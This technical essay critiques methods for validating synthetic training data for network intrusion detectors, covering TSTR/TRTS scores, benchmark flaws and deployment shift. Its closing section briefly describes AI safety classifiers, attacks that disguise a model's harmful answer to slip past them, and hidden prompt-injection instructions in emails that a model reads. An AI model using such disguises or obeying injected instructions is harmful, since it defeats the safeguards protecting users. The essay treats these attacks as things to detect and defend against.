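Vela and Pellicer's forensic study, published in July 2026, is a good worked case because their method passed the TSTR test on one dataset and failed badly on two others. Their tables also give enough detail to work out what kinds of mistakes the failing classifiers made.

Vela and Pellicer started with the roughly 2.8 million flow records (summaries of connections) in CICIDS2017, which have columns such as duration, packet counts and bytes per second. They fitted a generator to the real records, drew synthetic ones, and trained XGBoost (100 trees, each at most six levels deep) on the synthetic ones to separate attacks from benign traffic. They repeated this on two other public datasets, UNSW-NB15 and Kitsune. For each dataset, they also trained one classifier on real records and one on a mixture of real and synthetic records.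 The last three columns of the table give F1-macro on real test records.

| Dataset | Features | Mean KS distance | TRTR | TSTR | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | 78 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 45 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Kitsune | 7 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.96 |

They did not report TRTS.

### Generators for traffic tables

CTGAN, the generator Vela and Pellicer name, is a GAN with two additions that suit traffic tables. The first handles numeric columns such as duration, which often have several peaks because a name lookup takes milliseconds and a download takes minutes. CTGAN fits several bell curves to each numeric column and represents each value by its curve and its position on that curve. The second addition lets the user request a category, such as port scans, and trains the generator on rare categories more often than they occur in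 the data.

A Gaussian copula is simpler. It converts each column to a bell curve, measures the correlations between columns, draws new rows with the same correlations, and converts the columns back. Each column looks right on its own, but the method reproduces only relationships that a correlation can describe. Suppose port scans are shorter than benign connections and floods are longer. The correlation between duration and the attack label could then be near zero, and the copula would produce labels unrelated to duration.

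Other tabular generators include the TVAE, which compresses each row into a few numbers and learns to rebuild it. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from rows step by step, and a language model can write rows as text.

Some generators produce packets, which have to follow protocol rules, instead of flow tables. *Quantifying the Privacy Implications of High-Fidelity Synthetic Network Traffic* (2025) contrasts NetShare, a GAN that produces flow-level tables, with NetDiffusion, which treats traffic as images and generates packet headers. *NetSSM* (Chu and colleagues, 2025), which presents another packet generator, reports that NetDiffusion's uncorrected output had about 70% fewer correct TCP handshakes (the exchange that opens a connection) than real traffic. Such errors might not affect a classifier that reads only flow summaries, so they need a separate check.

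### A high score despite unrealistic columns

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance compares a column in the real data with the same column in the synthetic data. For each value v, the analyst computes the share of real records and the share of synthetic records at or below v. The KS distance is the largest difference between the two shares. It is 0 when the columns are identical and 1 when their ranges don't overlap. If 70% of real connections last less than a second but only 32% of synthetic ones do, the KS distance for duration is at least 0.38.

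An average KS distance of 0.38 over 78 columns is large. In a typical column, the deviations can't be concentrated in the tails of the distribution, although Vela and Pellicer write that they are. If two columns differ only in their tails, the KS distance between them can't exceed the share of records in those tails, so the tails would have to hold more than a third of the data.

The KS distance of any column is a lower limit on the total variation distance, because "at or below v" is one of the events that total variation distance covers. Apart from sampling error, the total variation distance on CICIDS2017 is therefore at least 0.38. Accuracy fell only from 0.98 for TRTR to 0.96 for TSTR, which by itself implies only that the distance is at least 0.01. The class ratio may explain part of the mismatch, since the synthetic training set was 60% benign, but a 20-point difference in that ratio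 could add at most 0.2 to any column's distance. Most of the mismatch evidently didn't matter to a classifier choosing between only two labels.

The KS distance also did not predict which datasets would fail. Kitsune had the smallest distance but the worst TSTR score. Vela and Pellicer also treat the moderate distances as evidence that the synthetic data protect privacy, but a generator could copy half of its training records exactly, fill the rest of its output with noise, and still have a large KS distance.

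The CICIDS2017 result is good, with some reservations. The error rate roughly doubled, from about 2% to 4%. Vela and Pellicer describe the difference in F1-macro as within cross-validation variance but don't publish that variance. They also don't say whether they kept each attack campaign on one side of the train-test split, or whether they fitted the generator on the training data alone. A mistake in either step could inflate TSTR.

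The precision and recall figures for this dataset also don't match its F1-macro scores. If they describe the attack class, F1-macro in the mixed-training row should be about 0.90, not the published 0.87. If they are averages over both classes, F1-macro can't exceed the mean of precision and recall, yet the TSTR row gives 0.96 with both at 0.95. Readers therefore can't work out how many attacks the classifier missed.

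### Counting the errors in the two failures

The figures for the other two datasets have four decimal places and are consistent, so anyone can rebuild the error counts from them. Write π for the base rate, r for recall and p for precision. Missed attacks are (1 − r)π of all records, and false alarms are rπ(1 − p)/p. Together they make up all the errors, so

π = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − r) + r(1 − p)/p].

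For TSTR on UNSW-NB15, accuracy is 0.7627, recall is 0.2032 and precision is 0.1584. Using these values, the formula gives an attack share of 0.2373 / (0.7968 + 1.0796), or 12.6% of the test records. The counts rebuilt from this share reproduce the published F1-macro of 0.5197, and the TRTR row gives a nearly identical share of 12.7%. On Kitsune, both rows give 21.0%. The table shows the counts per 10,000 real test records.

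| Outcome | UNSW-NB15, TRTR | UNSW-NB15, TSTR | Kitsune, TRTR | Kitsune, TSTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 1,223 | 257 | 2,045 | 2,101 |
| Attacks missed | 42 | 1,008 | 56 | 0 |
| False alarms | 34 | 1,365 | 221 | 7,390 |
| Benign records passed | 8,701 | 7,370 | 7,678 | 509 |

On UNSW-NB15, the classifier trained on synthetic data missed four attacks in five. Its accuracy was 76%, while a rule that labels everything benign would have an accuracy of 87%. The classifier did only slightly better than chance, though Vela and Pellicer call its performance "degraded but non-trivial". It flagged 1,622 records and caught 257 attacks, while flagging the same number at random would catch about 205.

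The Kitsune classifier failed in the opposite direction. It flagged 95% of all records, which explains its perfect recall. Its F1-macro of 0.24 is well below the 0.44 of a rule that labels everything benign. But none of the 509 records it labeled benign was an attack, whereas a random 509 would have included about 107. The classifier had therefore learned to tell some benign records from attacks, and a higher threshold might have given better results. An AUROC would have shown how much better, but Vela and Pellicer don't report one. They also don't give the class ratio of the synthetic Kitsune records. If most were attacks, that alone could have caused many of the false alarms.

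### Does the number of features explain the failures?

Vela and Pellicer attribute the difference in results to the number of features. They argue that a generator needs enough columns to capture what separates attacks from benign traffic, and they recommend synthetic-only training for datasets with at least 30 numeric features. But synthetic-only training failed on UNSW-NB15, which has 45 features by their count. A threshold somewhere between 45 and 78 would fit all three datasets, but other differences between the datasets could also explain the results, such as the number of attack types, which they count as eight in UNSW-NB15 and five in CICIDS2017. Three datasets are too few to tell which explanation is right.

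The number of features depends largely on the software that summarises the traffic. Goldschmidt and Chudá found that some datasets provide 10 to 15 features and others more than 100. A fairer test would keep the traffic the same and remove features.

Ammara, Ding and Tutschku (2025), in *Architectural Selection Framework for Synthetic Network Traffic*, came close to running this test. They fitted CTGAN to just 20 features of CICIDS2017 and got a TSTR F1 of 0.961, about the same as Vela and Pellicer got with 78. On NSL-KDD, an older intrusion dataset, CTGAN scored 0.969 with 25 features. Each of their scores is an average over twenty runs, which hardly varied. They had picked the features most informative about the label, so 20 arbitrary ones might do worse. The NSL-KDD features also include one that they describe as the connection's threat level, which may partly reveal the label. Still,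 the results show that a generator can succeed with fewer than 30 features.

The choice of generator mattered much more. With the same columns, a Gaussian mixture, which models the data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters, had an F1 of 0.37 on NSL-KDD and 0.47 on CICIDS2017. On NSL-KDD, nearly all of its synthetic records belonged to one class, so the classifier had almost no records from any other class to compare them with.

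*Generative AI for Encrypted Traffic Analysis* reports a TSTR accuracy of 93.1% from only seven features, but this is weak evidence that seven features are enough to detect attacks. The labels came from Isolation Forest, an algorithm that marks the most unusual records. The researchers set it to mark 10% of the traffic, so labelling everything normal would be about 90% accurate. Also, about 30% of the synthetic normal records were real ones with a little noise added.

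Vela and Pellicer's paper is also inconsistent about which generator they used. The methods section names CTGAN, but the discussion of the failures refers to "Gaussian Copula synthesis" and recommends CTGAN as a more expressive alternative for datasets with few features. If they used CTGAN for CICIDS2017 and a copula for the other two datasets, the change of generator could explain the results. If they used a copula throughout, the study does not test CTGAN. A copula might also need many columns, because with more columns it is more likely that some rise or fall steadily with the chance of an attack. Running both generators on all three datasets would show which explanation is right.

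### Mixing real and synthetic records

On CICIDS2017, mixed training gave an F1-macro of 0.87, worse than either real or synthetic data alone. Vela and Pellicer attribute this to the class ratio, because the mixture was 78% benign and the synthetic set 60%. That difference multiplies the odds that a record is benign by about 2.4. If the synthetic-trained classifier gave a record a 50% chance of being an attack, the new ratio would lower that to 30%. At the usual 50% threshold, only records with original scores between 50% and 70% would change from "attack" to "benign", and a classifier with 96% accuracy probably has few of those.

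The paper doesn't give the class ratio of the real training set. If that set was also mostly benign, as in most intrusion datasets, the ratio can't be the main cause, because the model trained on real data alone scored 0.97. A fault in how the two sets were combined seems at least as likely. To find out, an analyst could keep the real training set fixed and add increasing amounts of synthetic data with the same class ratio.

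On the other two datasets, mixed training brought the score back to the real baseline, and Vela and Pellicer recommend it for datasets with few features. Judging by the rebuilt counts, though, the synthetic records seem to have contributed nothing. Per 10,000 records of UNSW-NB15, the classifier trained on real data alone missed 42 attacks and raised 34 false alarms, while the mixed one missed 44 and raised 32, so each made 76 errors. On Kitsune, the totals were 277 and 276. XGBoost probably learned to treat real and synthetic records separately. Anyone with enough real records to make this mixture could have trained on the real ones alone.

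*PHANTOM* has a similar limitation. Its classifier had an F1 of 0.979 after training on synthetic attacks and 1.000 after training on either real data or a mixture of the two. Real data alone left no room for improvement, so the result shows only that adding synthetic samples did no harm on that test set. It does not support the researchers' conclusion that the synthetic samples complement the real ones.

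Replacing real records with synthetic ones is a stricter test than adding synthetic records, because it removes good data. *Beyond Real Traffic*, a study from Delft University of Technology, used a language model to generate synthetic training data for an intrusion detection system made of two neural networks. Detection got worse when the researchers replaced more than about 10% of the training data for the neural network that looks for sensor anomalies.

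*NetSSM* found almost the opposite. It replaced real training traffic with its generator's output in steps of 10%, from none to all, while keeping the training set the same size. Accuracy on real traffic stayed high throughout. The classifiers identified the application or type of service, such as video streaming, which may be easier than detecting attacks. The generator also learned from thousands of real traces and started each synthetic trace with a real packet, so its output may be closer to real traffic than records written by a prompted language model.

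For rare attacks, the useful comparison is between training on all the available real records and training on those records plus synthetic ones, with recall reported for each attack type. None of these mixing results includes recall by attack type.

### What TRTS could have settled

Vela and Pellicer had already trained a classifier on real data for each dataset, so they could have run TRTS just by applying it to the synthetic records. The results would have narrowed down the causes of both failures.

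If TRTS was high on UNSW-NB15, the next step would be to check the synthetic attacks for variety and for artefacts that reveal the label. If TRTS was low, TSTS would help to distinguish unrealistic inputs from wrong labels. A Gaussian copula that lost the link between features and labels would produce records that no classifier could label well, so TSTS would be low too. If TSTS was high and TRTS low, the synthetic data would have a clear pattern that differed from the one in the real data.

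On Kitsune, the separate results for attacks and benign records would matter most. The classifier trained on synthetic data labelled 94% of real benign traffic as attacks. If the classifier trained on real data also labelled most synthetic benign records as attacks, the generator had probably failed to reproduce normal traffic. If the real-trained classifier labelled both classes correctly, the class ratio and the threshold would be the next things to check.

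On CICIDS2017, the synthetic records were good for training but had large KS distances. Training on real data and testing on synthetic data (TRTS) would have shown whether the records could also serve as a test set.

Vela and Pellicer compared explanations of the classifier's decisions on real and synthetic records using SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from individual features. For port scans, the same three features (duration, number of forward packets and their average length) contributed most in both kinds of record. This supports the good TSTR score on CICIDS2017, but the classifier's predictions for two records can depend on the same features and still give different labels. They present no such analysis for UNSW-NB15 or Kitsune, where it could have shown which features misled the classifier.

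### A study that ran both tests

Zarkadis and Douligeris ran TSTR and TRTS in March 2026 on a collection built from four datasets: CIC-IDS-2017, CIC-IoT-2023, UNSW-NB15 and CIC-DDoS-2019. The collection's makers had reprocessed the original packet captures so that all records share the same 88 features. The task was to classify attacks by type, which is harder than separating attacks from benign traffic.

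Zarkadis and Douligeris trained eleven generators and eliminated seven with two automatic scores. The quality score, which had to reach 65%, measures how well the synthetic data match each real column and the correlations between columns. The diagnostic score, which had to reach 95%, checks data types and ranges. The next table shows a random forest's recall for each of the four remaining generators. The forest's TRTR recall was 95.63%.

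| Generator | Quality score | TSTR recall | TRTS recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN with mixture modelling | 98.91% | 95.38% | 96.51% |
| Diffusion model built from decision trees | 99.93% | 95.26% | 96.59% |
| DistilGPT2, a small language model | 99.94% | 95.26% | 96.59% |
| PATE-CTGAN | 65.00% | 3.60% | 0.02% |

For the first three generators, which Zarkadis and Douligeris judged useful and varied, TSTR recall is less than half a point below the baseline. But these are the generators whose output showed signs of copying. The selection method did nothing to prevent that, because the researchers computed both scores against the training set, and an exact copy of it would have scored 100% on each.

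The diffusion model and DistilGPT2 have matching test scores. Their distances from the real mix of attack types also match, to seven significant figures. If both generators were given the same list of labels, that would explain the matching distances but not the matching scores. The tables seem to contain at least one error, since the random forest's AUROC figures are the same as its recall figures, 96.56 and 95.63.

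Ammara and colleagues also tested random oversampling, the extreme case of copying, which duplicates real records. Although it creates no new traffic, it had a TSTR F1 of 0.9998 on NSL-KDD, close to the maximum of 1 and slightly above the 0.9994 for real training data.

The selection method also accepted PATE-CTGAN, which met the quality threshold exactly and then failed both tests. It rejected TVAE, which had a much higher quality score (83%) but a diagnostic score of only 87%. In the comparison by Ammara and colleagues, TVAE had the highest TSTR F1 (0.981) of the deep generators on NSL-KDD. Running TSTR on all eleven generators would have shown whether the rejected ones were worse.

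### Where the results disagree

Rathakrishnan and Gayan (2025), in *Generative AI for Cybersecurity*, also ran both tests, using CTGAN on NSL-KDD. They generated only the attacks and used real benign records throughout. A classifier trained on real data recognised 96.2% of the synthetic attacks, and one trained on synthetic attacks recognised 98.6% of the real ones. The researchers give no TRTR recall for comparison. Real benign traffic also makes TSTR easier than in the study by Vela and Pellicer, where the generator had to produce both classes.

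The two studies disagree most clearly on UNSW-NB15. Vela and Pellicer's synthetic version was almost useless for training, while Zarkadis and Douligeris lost less than half a point on a collection that includes traffic from the same source. Zarkadis and Douligeris's version had about twice as many features, which fits Vela and Pellicer's explanation. But their synthetic data also came from different generators, some of which may have copied real records, and their overall score could be high despite poor results on the UNSW-NB15 part. Laboratory artefacts in these benchmarks could also raise the scores in both studies.

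Diffusion models also had mixed results. Ammara and colleagues tested TabDDPM, which reached an accuracy of only 0.51 on NSL-KDD and needed too much memory and computing power to run on the 2.8 million records of CICIDS2017. The diffusion model that did well for Zarkadis and Douligeris used decision trees instead of a neural network and was trained on only about 170,000 records. Ammara and colleagues conclude that diffusion models are impractical for large traffic tables, but they tested only one design on one workstation.

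## When the real sample differs from deployment

TSTR and TRTS both compare the real sample P with the synthetic distribution Q. Neither uses data from the deployment distribution D, so neither can show whether P resembles D. A generator fitted to P also reproduces the gaps in P, so the TSTR score can equal the TRTR score while both overstate how well the classifier will work in deployment.

In a variant of the data-theft example, the real sample contains no thefts, although thefts make up 10% of the attacks in deployment. As before, a classifier catches 95% of attacks from the families in its training data and none from other families. A generator fitted to P produces no thefts either. An engineer who knows about the thefts could simulate realistic ones and add them, so that they make up 10% of the synthetic attacks. The last column shows how well the classifier trained on the synthetic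 data does in deployment.

| Synthetic data | TRTR recall | TSTR recall | TRTS recall | Recall in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the real sample | 95% | 95% | 95% | 85.5% |
| With simulated thefts added | 95% | 95% | 85.5% | 95% |

The added thefts improve the detector, but they lower TRTS because the real data used to train the classifier contains no thefts. An analyst who took the low TRTS as a sign of artefacts might delete these thefts, the most useful records in the set.

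A classifier's error in deployment can exceed its error on the real sample by as much as the total variation distance between P and D. TSTR and TRTS scores, even combined, provide no information about that distance.

### Four kinds of change

Deployment can differ from the real sample in its inputs, its base rate, what counts as an attack, and how attackers behave. None of these differences changes either score if the analyst keeps using the old real sample. The table shows what can happen if the analyst collects a new real sample but keeps the old synthetic data.

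| What changed | TSTR on the fresh sample | TRTS after retraining on the fresh sample |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Usually falls if the classifier relies on features that changed | May move, because the new classifier may rely on other features |
| Base rate | Precision, F1 and AUPRC move; recall, false-positive rate and AUROC don't | May move at a fixed threshold, because the new class ratio shifts the classifier's scores |
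| What counts as an attack | Falls, because the synthetic labels follow the old rule | Falls for the same reason |
| Attackers' behaviour | Recall falls, provided someone finds and labels the new attacks | May not move, because the new classifier may still recognise the old attacks |

Inputs change within a network as people connect new devices and install new applications. They also differ between networks. Goldschmidt and Chudá point out that the same attack with the same settings can produce different traffic on two networks.

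The correct label can change while the traffic stays the same. For example, a company might ban a remote-access tool that its staff used. The tool's connections then become policy violations, and every synthetic record that labels them normal is wrong.

Attackers can also study a detector and change the features it relies on. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) found that two kinds of feature in UNSW-NB15, the protocol and the time-to-live values, separate attacks from benign traffic with 98% accuracy. They fooled every model they tested by changing the attack records to use UDP and the time-to-live values of benign traffic. A published evasion method that needs access to a model's internals had fooled its target model every time, other neural networks only 79% of the time, and decision trees 17% of the time. A generator could easily copy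 the pattern in those two features, so a detector with an excellent TSTR score might be just as easy to fool.

Classifiers with the same score can also differ greatly under attack. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained four small classifiers on traffic from industrial devices, and all four had F1 scores of about 0.97 on held-out traffic. They then used an automated attack to alter 100 test records. Two classifiers still labelled about half of these records correctly, while the accuracy of the other two fell to 6%. However, the attack changed the classifiers' inputs directly, so some altered records may not correspond to traffic anyone could send.

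### The base rate in numbers

Suppose a detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The table shows what it does with a million events.

| Share of attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99.0% |
| One in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |

The detector is the same in both rows, but in the second its operators have to check about 105 false alarms for every attack they find.

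A balanced test set can also hide a large difference between real and synthetic training data. Suppose a detector trained on real data has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, one trained on synthetic data has a rate of 1%, and both have 95% recall. On a balanced test set, precision is 99.9% for the first detector (TRTR) and 99.0% for the second (TSTR), so the difference looks negligible. With one attack per 10,000 events, precision is 8.7% for the first and 0.94% for the second, and the second raises ten times as many false alarms.

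At that base rate, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about one in 10,500 for half of its alarms to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this target, an analyst would need to test it on about 32,000 independent benign events without a false alarm.

### How real are the benchmarks?

Many papers that report TSTR scores use public benchmarks as their real data. The most popular, CICIDS2017, records staged attacks and scripted users in a testbed, and several teams have found serious errors in it.

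One error is in how the software that summarised the traffic handled the end of TCP connections. It stopped at the first closing packet, although a connection closes only when both sides have sent one, and turned the leftover packets into separate records. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, found that these records make up 25.9% of the dataset. Each has the label of the connection it came from, so many "attack" records describe only the last packets of a connection.

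The labels are also unreliable. The dataset's makers labelled all traffic between an attacking machine and its victim during a set period as an attack, even if the attacker sent no data. When Engelen and colleagues corrected the connections and set aside those without data from the attacker, records of password guessing on web pages fell from 1,507 to 151. Records of cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page, fell from 652 to 27.

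About 41% of the original attack records come from a denial-of-service tool called Hulk, which is meant to keep a server's connections open. The testbed version sent requests to close them, so the attack didn't work.

These errors affect what a classifier learns. In the original data, two-thirds of the infected machines' attempts to reach the botnet's controller had failed, and a random forest learned to recognise failed connections instead of botnet traffic. Its F1 for botnet traffic was 0.60 on the original data and 0.99 on the corrected data. The problem was not visible in the average F1 over all records, which was 0.99 both times.

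*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* also reports duplicated packets, packets in the wrong order and incorrectly labelled attacks. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) examined both CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*. On their corrected version of the 2017 data, Campos got much better results for unseen attack campaigns.

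Corrected labels can't fix a poorly designed testbed. All the denial-of-service tools in CICIDS2017 attacked the same web page. As a result, the server sent back within 1% of 11,595 bytes in 97% of these attacks, Flood and colleagues found after discounting errors in how the software split connections. No benign connection had that value. A random forest with three simple features matched the 99.7% accuracy of LUCID, a neural network with 100 inputs that its designers had tested on the same attacks.

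Such patterns may not carry over even to a closely related dataset. In the 2018 dataset, a random forest using only the size of the sender's initial TCP window identified Hulk traffic almost perfectly, but one using the same feature in the 2017 dataset identified no Hulk records.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* describes a similar problem in a recording of Mirai, malware that takes over household devices. All benign activity seems to stop when the attack begins, 74 minutes in. A simple rule that counts packets in ten-second windows caught 99.6% of the malicious packets at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Kitsune, a detector made of neural networks, caught 88.2%.

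A generator can reproduce an artefact as easily as a real sign of an attack, and doing so raises its score on both tests. A TSTR score on CICIDS2017, such as the 0.96 that Vela and Pellicer report, therefore measures how well synthetic data can replace one laboratory's recording.

This problem extends beyond intrusion detection. *Dos and Don'ts* reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that 90% had at least some sampling bias, meaning their data did not properly represent the task being studied. More than half relied at least partly on laboratory tests without discussing the tests' practical limits.

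### What happens on another network

The newest cross-network results are poor. Hakim and colleagues trained their four classifiers on Edge-IIoTset and tested them on two other datasets, Gotham and WUSTL-IIoT-2021, without retraining. Attacks made up 10.6% of the Gotham traffic and 7.3% of the WUSTL traffic. F1 scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.28 on Gotham and from 0.09 to 0.13 on WUSTL, compared with 0.97 on Edge-IIoTset.

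The false-positive rates, calculated from the published figures, show how bad these results are. The table gives them for two of the classifiers, a decision tree and a small recurrent neural network.

| Test traffic | Decision tree, recall | Decision tree, false-positive rate | Neural network, recall | Neural network, false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset | 95% | 0.7% | 95% | 0.7% |
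| Gotham | 57% | 56% | 61% | 34% |
| WUSTL-IIoT-2021 | 98% | 99% | 67% | 99% |

On Gotham, the decision tree did no better than random guessing. On WUSTL, it flagged almost everything, and the neural network flagged a larger share of benign traffic than of attacks.

One cause was the classifiers' reliance on network ports, the numbers that direct traffic to a particular service. The researchers had replaced exact port numbers with four broad categories to stop the classifiers from memorising them. But the tree's most influential feature was still a port category, "no destination port", which applied to 40.5% of the attack traffic in Edge-IIoTset, 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL. Ports are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Hakim and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which classifiers that didn't use ports still lost up to 30 points of F1-macro between datasets.

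The experiment also made transfer harder than necessary. The classifiers had only 16 simple inputs because the three datasets share few features. WUSTL doesn't record TCP flags (which show, for example, whether a packet opens or closes a connection), so the researchers set those four inputs to zero.

Hakim and colleagues also report that WUSTL looks easier than Gotham on "balanced" test sets but harder on sets with the natural share of attacks. The decision tree's F1 on WUSTL was 0.530 on the balanced set and 0.134 on the natural one. But judging by their figures, the balanced sets were about 37% attacks for WUSTL and only 10% for Gotham. A rule that flags everything would have an F1 of 0.54 and 0.14 on the two WUSTL sets, almost the same as the tree. The tree's recall was 97.6% on both, so the change in F1 reflects the share of attacks rather than the difficulty of the network.

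*Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that performance dropped sharply when models were trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on TON_IoT, and also in the reverse direction. These tests used only the seven features the datasets share, so some of the drop probably comes from the missing features. Hakim and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same 16 inputs on all three networks.

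*From Detection to Response* (2026) reports accuracies of 99.84% on the 2018 successor to CICIDS2017 and 95.30% on UNSW-NB15, and describes this as strong generalisation. But the researchers adjusted the class weights and oversampling for UNSW-NB15, which suggests that they trained a new model on it. If so, the result shows that the same design can learn each dataset, but not that a detector trained on one network works on another.

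None of these studies used synthetic training data, but they show how badly a model trained on real data can perform on another network. A model trained on synthetic data could fail the same way even if its TSTR score matches the real-data baseline.

### Training on the past and testing on the future

A split by date imitates deployment in one respect, since the detector has to handle traffic from after its training. The analyst chooses a cut-off date, fits the generator and both classifiers using only earlier records, and computes TRTR and TSTR separately for each later month. If the two scores fall at different rates, one kind of training data is becoming outdated faster than the other.

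For *TESSERACT*, the best-known work on such splits, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) collected 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. They trained detectors on the 2014 apps and tested them on apps from the following four years. They report that the performance of well-known detectors can fall by up to 50% when the training apps predate the test apps and the share of malware is realistic. Random splits hide this decline partly because malware comes in families, and one early variant in the training set can help a classifier recognise many later ones.

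Even this test was easier than deployment, because Kan and colleagues left out "grayware", apps that only a few antivirus programs flag. They estimated that grayware made up about 9% of the collection they sampled from. *Dos and Don'ts* warns against removing cases with uncertain labels from test data, because a deployed detector can't skip them.

A split by date needs data from a long period. CICIDS2017 covers only one working week, and its makers ran all five denial-of-service tools on the same day, so splitting it by date mostly separates one type of attack from another. With better data, the test shows how well the detector would have worked through past changes, but the next change may be larger or of a different kind.

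### Holding out families and networks

To estimate how a detector handles a new type of attack, an analyst can remove one whole attack family from the training data, train the classifiers, and measure their recall on that family at a fixed false-positive rate, then repeat this for every family. For TSTR, the analyst must also remove the family from the generator's training data, or the synthetic data will include examples of it.

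This works only if the families really differ. Flood and colleagues found that in UNSW-NB15, the three most common combinations of packet counts among "exploits" also account for 40% of two other families, "shellcode" and "reconnaissance". They repeated an earlier study of a method meant to adapt a detector to a new family from only 100 examples. With exploits as the new family, the method raised accuracy from 0.82 to 0.88. After they removed the overlapping records and some suspicious features, the method reached only 0.835, and an ordinary neural network trained for longer reached 0.844.

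Attack families from one testbed may also share artefacts, so a classifier can recognise the "new" attack by the machine that sent it. A truly new attack may differ more from the known families than they differ from each other.

Holding out a whole network removes many of these shared artefacts. The analyst fits the generator and both classifiers on one network and computes TRTR and TSTR on another, using the same features throughout. The two networks should come from different groups if possible. CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor come from the same institute and use many of the same attack tools, yet Campos found a large drop in detection between them, with XGBoost trained on the 2017 data catching only 23.5% of the attacks in the 2018 data.

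A detector's success on a few other networks is weak evidence that it will work on the next one. If it works on two independently chosen networks, the formula for zero misses gives a 95% upper bound of 78% on the share of networks where it would fail.

Flood and colleagues suggest also testing against deliberately varied attacks. They generated denial-of-service traffic for 60 combinations of connection speed and web-page size, while CICIDS2017 has just one combination. This tests how well a detector handles the changes that the test's designers thought to include.

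### Reweighting to the expected base rate

If only the base rate differs, the analyst needs no new data. The analyst can calculate precision in deployment from the recall and false-positive rate measured on the real test set and the expected base rate. For AUPRC, the analyst weights each attack by the expected share of attacks in deployment divided by their share in the test set, and each benign case by the corresponding ratio for benign cases.

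The random forest results from Campos show how much precision depends on the share of attacks in the test set. Precision was 0.90 when training on the 2017 data and testing on the 2018 data, but 0.54 the other way round. Campos concludes that precision degrades markedly when models train on the 2018 data. But attacks made up only about 20% of the 2017 test set, compared with about 58% of the 2018 one, because Campos had discarded most of the 2018 benign records. Training on the 2018 data gave a lower false-positive rate, at about 8.5% instead of 11%. If attacks had made up 58% of both test sets, precision would have been 0.90 when training on the 2017 data and 0.87 when training on the 2018 data. With one attack per 10,000 events, it would be below 1% in both directions.

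The expected base rate is uncertain. Kan and colleagues found that estimates of the share of Android apps that are malicious range from 6% to 16%. For the detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, precision is 8.7% with one attack per 1,000 events and 0.1% with one per 100,000, so it makes sense to report precision as a range.

The same approach works for a change in the mix of attacks. The analyst multiplies the recall for each attack family by that family's expected share and adds the results. But reweighting assumes that attacks within each family look the same in deployment as in the test set, and it can't account for a family with no test records.

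### Running the classifier silently

The most direct check is to run the classifier on live traffic without letting it block anything or alert anyone. *Dos and Don'ts* recommends deployment where possible, because it can reveal problems that no laboratory test would, although privacy or ethics sometimes rule it out. A silent trial could run as follows:

1. Fix the classifier and its threshold before the trial.
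2. Record its score for every event.
3. Have analysts investigate a random sample of the events it would have flagged, which gives an estimate of precision.
4. Have them investigate a sample of the events it passed, with more from those that scored just below the threshold.

The hard part is finding the missed attacks. With one attack per 10,000 events and a recall of 95%, the detector misses five attacks in every million events. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged events would contain 0.05 missed attacks on average. Sampling more heavily from the highest-scoring unflagged events helps only if the missed attacks are among them. A security team can stage attacks during the trial to measure recall, but these may be as unrepresentative as the attacks in a testbed.

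Comparing two classifiers is much easier. If one trained on real data and one trained on synthetic data both score the same live traffic, analysts need to investigate only the events on which they disagree, and don't have to find the attacks that both missed. Suppose the classifier trained on real data flags 200 events that the other doesn't, 12 of them attacks, and the one trained on synthetic data flags 500 that the first doesn't, four of them attacks. The first classifier then catches eight more attacks and raises 308 fewer false alarms.

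A silent trial can't show how attackers will respond to the detector, because the detector takes no action against them during the trial. The trial also covers only one period on one network, and may not include any rare attacks.

### Repeating the check

These results go out of date, so the team needs to repeat the checks on a schedule and after any major change to the network. It helps to score the old synthetic data against the new real sample before refitting the generator, because if the sample and the generator change together, the team can't tell which one changed the score.

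Retraining on new data doesn't always solve the problem, so each update needs its own test. Hakim and colleagues updated their classifiers with labelled traffic from Gotham. The decision tree's F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.64 with 14,805 new records but didn't improve with smaller amounts. The recurrent network reached 0.59 with 2,961 records, then fell to 0.43 with 14,805. A third classifier never improved. The study doesn't show which classifier adapts best, because the tree was retrained on the old and new data together, while the neural networks were retrained only on the new data.

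Reliable labels take time, and *Dos and Don'ts* suggests waiting until they are stable, so the most recent traffic is always missing from the check. In the meantime, the team can train a classifier to tell last month's traffic from this month's, in the same way as a real-versus-synthetic classifier. The classifier needs no attack labels and can give early warning that the inputs have changed. It can't detect a change in what counts as an attack, and it would probably miss a new attack that makes up only a tiny share of the traffic.

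## Checking synthetic training data for AI safety classifiers

Researchers who build intrusion detectors have recordings of attacks, though most come from laboratories. Developers of AI safety classifiers often have hardly any examples of what they want to catch, so they ask a language model to write the training data. They do have plenty of ordinary conversation, so they can measure false alarms much better than missed attacks.

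### What the classifiers read

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, one classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the answer as the model writes it, and either can block the exchange. Testers later found attacks that disguised the answer to look harmless on its own, so the 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, uses a classifier that checks the answer together with the prompt.

Injection detectors look for instructions hidden in material, such as an email, that a model reads during a task. The user is usually innocent, and the attacker is whoever wrote the hidden instructions. Ordinary emails also contain instructions, which makes injections harder to detect.

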